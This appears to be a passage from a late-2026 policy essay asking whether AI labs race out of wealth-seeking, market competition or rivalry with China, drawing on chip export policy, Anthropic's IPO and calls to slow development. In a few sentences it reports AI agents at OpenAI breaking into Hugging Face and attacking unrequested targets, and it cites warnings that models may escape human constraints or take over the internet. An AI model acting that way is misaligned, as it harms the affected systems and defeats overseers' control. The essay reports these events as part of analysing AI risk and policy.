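American policy on selling AI chips to China changed repeatedly. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then reversed itself three months later and allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet the American limits. After meeting Xi Jinping that autumn, Trump announced in December that Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the American government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider applications for such sales case by case.

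A government that expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to get there in return for a quarter of the sale price. The decision makes more sense if officials saw AI as a long commercial competition, or simply wanted a trade deal. It is hard to reconcile with the sprint that Aschenbrenner described, though it does not show that officials had stopped caring about China.

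China was not eager to buy, either. Graylin reports that its government made companies get approval before buying H200s. In the spring of 2026, remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter it reported in November, about 2% of its revenue. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company then stopped the shipments and left Chinese data centres out of its next forecast. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's chair, said that "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

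By early December, Washington had still not settled how strictly to control chip exports to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States needed no further restrictions on exports of older Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reports that a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, revived the argument over whether the controls were strict enough. On 3 December Huang answered a Senate committee's questions about the smuggling of American chips into China.

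### What China was trying to do

China's main AI policy of the period was the 2025 "AI+" plan, which aimed to spread AI through the economy. Transformer notes that the plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a national AGI project would probably require.

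Officials were worrying about jobs at the same time. In 2024 Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, asked about a dozen Chinese policy specialists to rank seven risks of AI, and they ranked its effect on employment sixth. In early 2026 a similar group ranked it second, almost level with misinformation. The groups were small, but policy moved in the same direction. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that the AI+ plan itself called for assessments of the risk to employment. A Beijing arbitrator also ruled that a company could not dismiss someone merely because AI could do the job. Such measures would slow the use of AI in offices rather than AI research, so they do not rule out a race to AGI, but they suggest that the government has other priorities.

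Several Chinese companies want to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said so, but their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree more than American ones about how to reach AGI. Some prominent researchers in China, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think AI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

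Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets Chinese economic officials, compared the two countries' approaches in his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*. He wrote that Americans pursue AI as Daoists once pursued immortality, hoping that a general model will suddenly become godlike. He likened China's approach to a skilled craftsman's, with many companies adapting AI to mines, ports, hospitals and workshops and earning money from customers. Di expects the American investment boom to end like the dot-com bubble.

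Di still wants China to win. He compares its free, open models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", because they attract developers and poorer countries first and stop American companies from gaining a monopoly. He urges China to use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to win customers abroad, even at a loss. Di's essay is evidence that China is competing for foreign markets rather than sprinting to superintelligence. The essay may overstate how deliberate the strategy is, since Graylin attributes the open models to competition between Chinese companies and points out that ByteDance's popular chatbot, Doubao, is closed.

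By late 2026, Chinese officials were discussing more extreme dangers. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

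The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders regard AI only as a useful technology like electricity, but it is not evidence that China was already racing in 2025. A government that takes superintelligence seriously might try to restrain it or, as Rendall and colleagues warned, to build it first. Because the essay was about governance and came with promises of regulation, it points more towards restraint, though one essay is not enough to predict what Chinese leaders will do.

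### How far behind China was

Estimates of China's position depend on whether they measure models or the computers that run them. Graylin wrote in the spring of 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 12–14 months to about two or three. Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. These comparisons rely on standard tests, which may miss differences on long or unusual tasks.

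The gap in computing was much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best ones use more energy for the same work. If the largest sites grew threefold a year, as spending on frontier computing had, Huawei's site would be almost two and a half years behind. The estimate compares single sites, not whole countries, and Chinese companies also use many smaller data centres. They were also starting to rely on domestic chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips already handled a substantial part of the traffic for one of its models, TechNode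 reported.

Both estimates can be right, because Chinese labs can learn quickly from American models and publications but cannot copy a data centre. Which matters more depends on how people expect AI to advance. If the next large step needs millions of chips, as Amodei argued, China was further from it than its models' test scores suggest. If better methods are enough, a lead of two or three months was too small to reassure anyone in Washington.

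On either measure, each American lab had closer rivals at home, and a lab that paused for a month would have lost customers to one of them first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a critique that makes the same point, describing the race to AGI as one that companies based mostly in the United States "run against each other".

### Could the companies have meant it?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has made the fullest case against the race story. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* summarizes his argument as a contrast between China's long-term development goals and Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he concludes elsewhere that people linked to the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story. He also calls it a "dangerous fiction"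 because it could persuade China to start racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked with Transformer's writer on the research behind its article, so the two are not independent sources.

His evidence about China is good, but it mainly shows that the belief that China was sprinting was wrong. Companies could still have sincerely believed it, and if they did, they would have hurried just as much as if it were true.

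The AI Now Institute argues that the race with China brings the companies government support, makes any demand for accountability look like a threat to the nation, and helps make them too strategically important to fail. Industry had already used the race as an argument against a federal data protection law and against antitrust reforms in 2022. The institute says the benefits have since grown from lighter regulation to investment, subsidies and export controls. Glickman, Kak and Myers West add that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country more competitive. The institute acknowledges that the race has also hurt some companies, since chip controls closed a large market to Nvidia and made Oracle unhappy. These losses weaken any claim that the whole industry invented the threat for profit.

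Defenders of the companies can reply that a company may profit from an argument it sincerely believes, so the profit alone doesn't show that it was insincere. Aschenbrenner warned in an essay that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have written the essay to attract investors, but someone who believed it would have bought the same shares. Likewise, a lab that truly feared China would want more electricity, faster permits and fewer legal obstacles.

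Better evidence comes from cases where fear of China and profit call for different actions. According to the AI Now Institute, OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the American government did not give it enough support. A company that mainly wanted America to win would not make that threat, although OpenAI may have been bluffing. Nvidia kept asking to sell chips to China, though the American government called it a rival. Anthropic's support for testing its own models suggests that profit did not always come first, as does its support for chip controls that hurt Nvidia, an important supplier to the industry. But those controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Anthropic gives up little by supporting them.

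Companies' internal documents would be better evidence than their letters to Washington. If fear of China drove the companies, their plans for training and releasing models should refer to what Chinese labs were about to do, and managers should have been willing to delay a release to protect the model from Chinese theft. If China was mainly a lobbying argument, it should appear often in papers for the policy staff but rarely in the training and release plans, which would refer to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic instead.

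A credible agreement with China would also test whether rivalry was the companies' main reason for opposing regulation. Transformer reported in 2026 that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side. If inspectors could confirm that China was holding back, companies that had opposed regulation only because of China should drop their objections. If companies kept opposing the same rules for a new reason, that would show that China had never been their main reason.

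## Predictions that separate the three accounts, and the events that test them

People who were hurrying for different reasons would respond differently to several changes, such as an agreement with China. The table shows what each account predicts for five such changes.

| Change | Wealth account | Market account | China account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers become rich | Some stop or work less, and most buy shares in other AI companies | Labs replace those who leave and keep their pace | People who believe in the contest keep working |
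| Expected dates for AGI move later | Less hurry to acquire shares | Labs spend less | Officials favour slower projects, such as power stations |
| Model prices fall to cost | Workers move to companies that still make profits | Weaker labs leave the market | The government pays for what investors no longer will |
| China falls further behind | No change | No change, or slightly more spending | The United States slows down or takes more precautions |
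| Governments offer all firms a binding slowdown | People without shares welcome it, and large shareholders may not | Most labs accept | Officials accept only if it also binds China |

The three accounts lead to different predictions about an engineer whose shares come to be worth $20 million. Under the wealth account, she can stop working if she feared poverty after AI replaced her, but she may carry on if she feared ending up below other people, because her colleagues have become rich too. That account therefore gives no clear prediction about her hours, but in either case she should spread her savings across several AI companies. Under the winner-take-all account, her employer's plans don't depend on her wealth, so a lab that expects the winner to take most of the market will replace her or offer her more shares to stay. Under the China account, she was working to keep China from dominating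 the world, and getting rich gives her no reason to stop.

Suppose that forecasters push AGI back by five years. Workers who own little have five more years of wages to invest, so they can take a university post or a weekend off. The labs' prize comes later, which cuts its present value by 38% at a discount rate of 10% a year. In Tullock's model firms cut their spending in proportion, so five firms competing for a $1,000 billion prize would each spend $99 billion instead of $160 billion. Officials would have time to build factories and power stations. All three accounts predict less hurry, so this change only separates them from simpler explanations, such as engineers just wanting money or fearing a layoff. Engineers with those motives have little reason to care when AGI arrives.

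If model prices fell to the cost of running the models, AI would replace workers sooner while the labs' shares lost value. Someone afraid of falling into the underclass would then leave the labs for a chipmaker, or for a company that uses cheap AI to sell something else. Labs without other income would have to close or merge until the survivors could raise prices. The military value of a model doesn't depend on its price, so a government set on beating China would pay for development itself, which would require far more money than it has spent so far.

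China falling behind is the most useful change in the table, because the market and China accounts may predict opposite responses to it. On the China account, the labs could slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a bigger lead can take more precautions, and American officials who feared only China could let the labs do so. On the market account, the labs might spend more. Each American lab's closest rivals are other American labs, and cheap Chinese models limit what they can all charge for ordinary work. If Chinese developers dropped out, the American market would be worth more to whichever lab won it. Chinese models have been catching up, so these predictions have not been tested.

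If the labs were racing for a market, most of them would benefit from a slowdown that bound them all. In the example with five firms, a rule that halved spending would save each firm $80 billion. A lab that had fallen far behind might still refuse, because the rule could lock in the current ranking. On the personal wealth account, workers who don't yet own shares would benefit from a slowdown because it keeps human labour valuable for longer, while support from those who own a lot would depend on how it affected the share price. Officials who feared China would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before they agreed to a slowdown.

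The accounts also make different predictions about how American labs will treat one another. The China account predicts that they will pool their chips and discoveries. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so five equal labs that combined their computers would advance about 2.2 times as fast as one alone. The winner-take-all account predicts that each lab will pay to develop its own similar models and keep its methods secret, which is what the labs do. This is evidence against the China account as an explanation of the companies' behaviour, but it isn't decisive, because antitrust law might forbid the labs from combining and officials may think that competition makes them work harder.

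### What Anthropic's share offering has shown so far

Anthropic's first public sale of shares, on 19 November 2026, comes closest to an experiment in making AI workers rich. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and other awards covering more than 1.1 billion shares. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) calculates that these holdings were worth about $232 billion at the offer price of $83, an average of $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

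The average hides large differences between early and recent employees. In *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (Smith, 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith quotes estimates by Andrew Benson that assume a valuation of $2 trillion. Smith put the actual figure, counting all options, at about 80% of that, so the amounts below are a fifth lower than Benson's:

| Hired | Employees | Approximate holding each |
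|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 300–500 | $90–320 million |
| 2024 | 440–640 | $160–240 million |
| 2025 | 1,360 | $55–75 million |
| 2026 | 3,000 | $8–16 million |

Other estimates are lower. Hill.com, which Cameron cites through CNN, estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. On those figures, the typical employee had a little over $10 million. The people in *The Permanent Grind Class* thought they would need at least $10 million to escape the underclass, so about half of Anthropic's staff had reached that threshold, on paper, by the time the market opened.

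They could not spend most of it. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after Anthropic reports its results for 2026, Fore writes. These terms are more generous than usual. Newly listed companies often stop insiders from selling anything for several months, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026). But someone with $10 million in shares could raise only $1 million on the first day, before tax. Only those with at least $100 million in shares, perhaps 600 people, could raise $10 million that day. The offering has not yet tested what the rest would do with enough money to stop working.

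On the morning of the sale, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether people would leave in large numbers. By early December the shares had traded for only about two weeks, which was too short a time to tell. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee had been at Anthropic for only about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). The short tenure mostly reflects hiring rather than departures, since Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024. Recent hires also have a strong reason to stay, because technology companies usually hand over shares in instalments over several years, and people who leave early give up the rest.

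Employees' spending plans are slightly more informative. Many wanted to buy and furnish family homes or support relatives, and some were looking into gifts worth millions, according to a New York Times report that Kanchwala (2026) summarises in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*. Most people who come into money do the same. One would not expect this of people preparing for a world in which only owners of AI have an income, although people who feared the underclass also wanted homes for their relatives. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The founders took nearly $2 billion from the offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026), about 1.4% of their combined holdings.

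A better test will come in 2027, when employees can sell the next 35%. If those with more than $100 million leave or cut their hours while recent hires stay, many probably wanted a particular sum and stopped when they had it. If they sell Anthropic shares to buy Nvidia's and Google's, that would support the wealth account. If they stay and buy houses, they may like the work. Leaving won't always mean that someone has stopped competing in AI, because some people may leave to start another AI company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

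### What stood in the way of a slowdown

No government offered the labs a binding slowdown in 2026, but people throughout the industry asked for something close to one. The obstacles they named give some idea of what kept the race going.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By early August, 1,324 had signed it (Willison, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by SmarterX). Dario Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

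Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed them with a company statement that placed the need "at some point in the future". The blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, argues that companies and governments have to prepare early, or they will be unable to coordinate when it matters. Signing was easy, since it committed nobody to anything. Still, many of the signatories owned shares that might lose value if the labs slowed down, so their signatures are some evidence against the view that AI workers care only about getting rich.

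Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the difficulty of slowing down to competition between labs, each of which would lose by doing so alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, also blamed domestic rivalry, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing each other towards AI that improves itself, Axios reported. However, OpenAI paused some of its model development for two weeks without waiting for rivals, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A lab could risk a pause that short even in a winner-take-all market.

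Days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed how a large group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them even a year or two more.

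Amodei's plan has three steps, and he expects different obstacles at each. First, labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Commercial incentives work against such an agreement, and some forms of it would need government support to be legal. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, whose compliance would be hard to check.

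Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell its shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. A leader gains from a rule that keeps everyone in their current place, so the market account predicts a proposal like this one. The account explains the support of Altman and Musk less well, because their companies were behind. But a rule would save them money too, and agreeing committed them to nothing until there was one to obey.

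Antitrust law turned out to be an obstacle. Customers lose when companies agree to compete less, whether the aim is safety or higher profit. In the example with five firms, the agreement that saves each firm $80 billion would look much like a cartel. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the public support of the companies' leaders for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

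Rivals may lawfully reach the same opinion separately, so the subscribers will probably have to show that the leaders agreed on something, not just that they made similar public statements. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) similarly argues that policymakers already have the tools to remove the labs' fear of prosecution. If they do remove it, labs that keep racing will no longer be able to give that fear as a reason.

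Officials gave China as the reason not to pause. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the same objection to Amodei's proposal.

On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and the administration was considering whether to make it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

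President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the two governments had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This fits poorly with Bessent's argument. If the only reason not to pause is that China won't, a government should want to find out whether that is true. Officials may have thought that nobody could verify a Chinese promise, or they may have had other reasons not to slow the labs.

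In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and control of the overall pace. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

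If Graylin's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models is right, a single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up the whole American lead. Amodei's position therefore depends on China's shortage of chips, which is why he wants to keep export controls while the labs slow down. Someone who believes in the sprint but doubts the controls will work would have to oppose the plan.

Investors came up less often, although the labs depend on them. According to Quartz, Amodei described a "trap" in an earlier essay, in which the trillions of dollars at stake make restraint difficult. Anthropic has since gained public shareholders, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that some people doubt its safety culture can survive them. These shareholders bought in even though Anthropic warned in the offering document that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks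 to humanity".

### How the accounts reinforce one another

Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which gives them a personal stake in winning. A slowdown that lowered Anthropic's share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million. An employee may join because she fears falling into the underclass, then support faster releases because her savings depend on them. Competition between labs also affects how people think about their own wealth, because it makes some researchers very rich and other people notice. Smith quotes Sarah Chieng, who asks what "a normal career" looks like when one's peers are making fortunes before they turn 25.

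Talk of China helps companies avoid rules that would slow all of them down. Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, complained that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, Axios reported. Without such rules, a lab that wants to be careful has to act alone and may lose customers. Fear of China can therefore make companies race harder even if nobody who works at them shares that fear.

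Some policies serve several motives at once. Willison notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which one developer trains its model on huge numbers of another model's answers. A crackdown would slow Chinese labs, protect Anthropic from cheap imitations and support the value of its employees' shares. Nobody can tell from the request alone which of these Amodei cares about most.

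Because the motives interact, it is hard to give each a separate weight. Suppose an engineer would work 50 hours a week if she had no shares and her company had no close rival, 55 with only one of the two, and 80 with both, because the rival makes the value of her shares depend on the next release. Taking away either the shares or the rival would cut her week by 25 hours. Each therefore seems to explain 25 of her 30 extra hours, which adds up to 50.

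The opposite error is also possible. Suppose either company lobbying or legislators' fear of China is enough to defeat a safety bill. If both are present, the bill would still fail without one of them, so a researcher who studied them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Comparing periods of faster and slower racing doesn't separate the motives either, because a breakthrough that makes AGI seem closer increases workers' fear for their wages, companies' hopes of a prize and officials' fear of China at the same time. The most useful events are those that change only one motive, such as the lifting of a limit on share sales.

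### Which kinds of entrenchment could people undo?

If the race leads to lock-in, the wealth account suggests the result would be a permanent class of owners, the market account a dominant company, and the China account a dominant state.

Governments have the most experience with dominant companies. They can break one up, stop it from buying rivals, or make it let customers move their data elsewhere. Competitors may weaken a dominant company before governments do, as the turnover among models in 2025 and 2026 suggests. Anthropic's valuation doesn't require a single winner, although Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor, told Cameron that the figure "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". Smith, who bought shares, calculated that he would more than double his money if Anthropic became only as valuable as Google or Microsoft, which have prospered side by side for years. A dominant lab would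 be much harder to dislodge if its AI could improve itself faster than regulators could act. Amodei's proposed speed limits would give regulators more time. It would also help if officials were willing to break up a company that claimed the country needed it against China.

Breaking up a company does not necessarily make its owners poorer. John D. Rockefeller became richer after the American government split up Standard Oil in 1911, because he kept his shares in the successor companies and their prices rose. At its height, his fortune equaled about 2% of American output. The same fraction today would be roughly $600 billion, and Musk already has about $900 billion, according to Fore. Smith cites a comparison in which Anthropic's founders and employees hold as much wealth as the poorest third of Americans combined. Many of these founders and employees may lose much of their wealth if another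 lab wins, but that wealth would then belong to other owners of AI.

Taxes could reduce such fortunes, as could public funds that give everyone shares. Amodei's suggestions include wage insurance and possibly a basic income or "universal capital accounts", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Gifts would help much less. The founders' pledges could exceed $100 billion, but that is only about $300 per American. Taxing the owners is easiest while most voters still earn wages and, if Trammell and Patel are right, before very fast growth makes it easy for capital to move abroad.

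A dominant state would be the hardest to undo, because no court or tax office has authority over it, but it is unclear whether one could arise. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when a country's strength also depends on its factories, energy, minerals and allies. If a lead in AI is only one advantage among many, other countries can catch up or join forces against the leader, as they have against strong states before. They can't if the lead is decisive in Bostrom's sense. The remaining check would then be the leading country's own citizens, who might have lost their economic leverage by that time.
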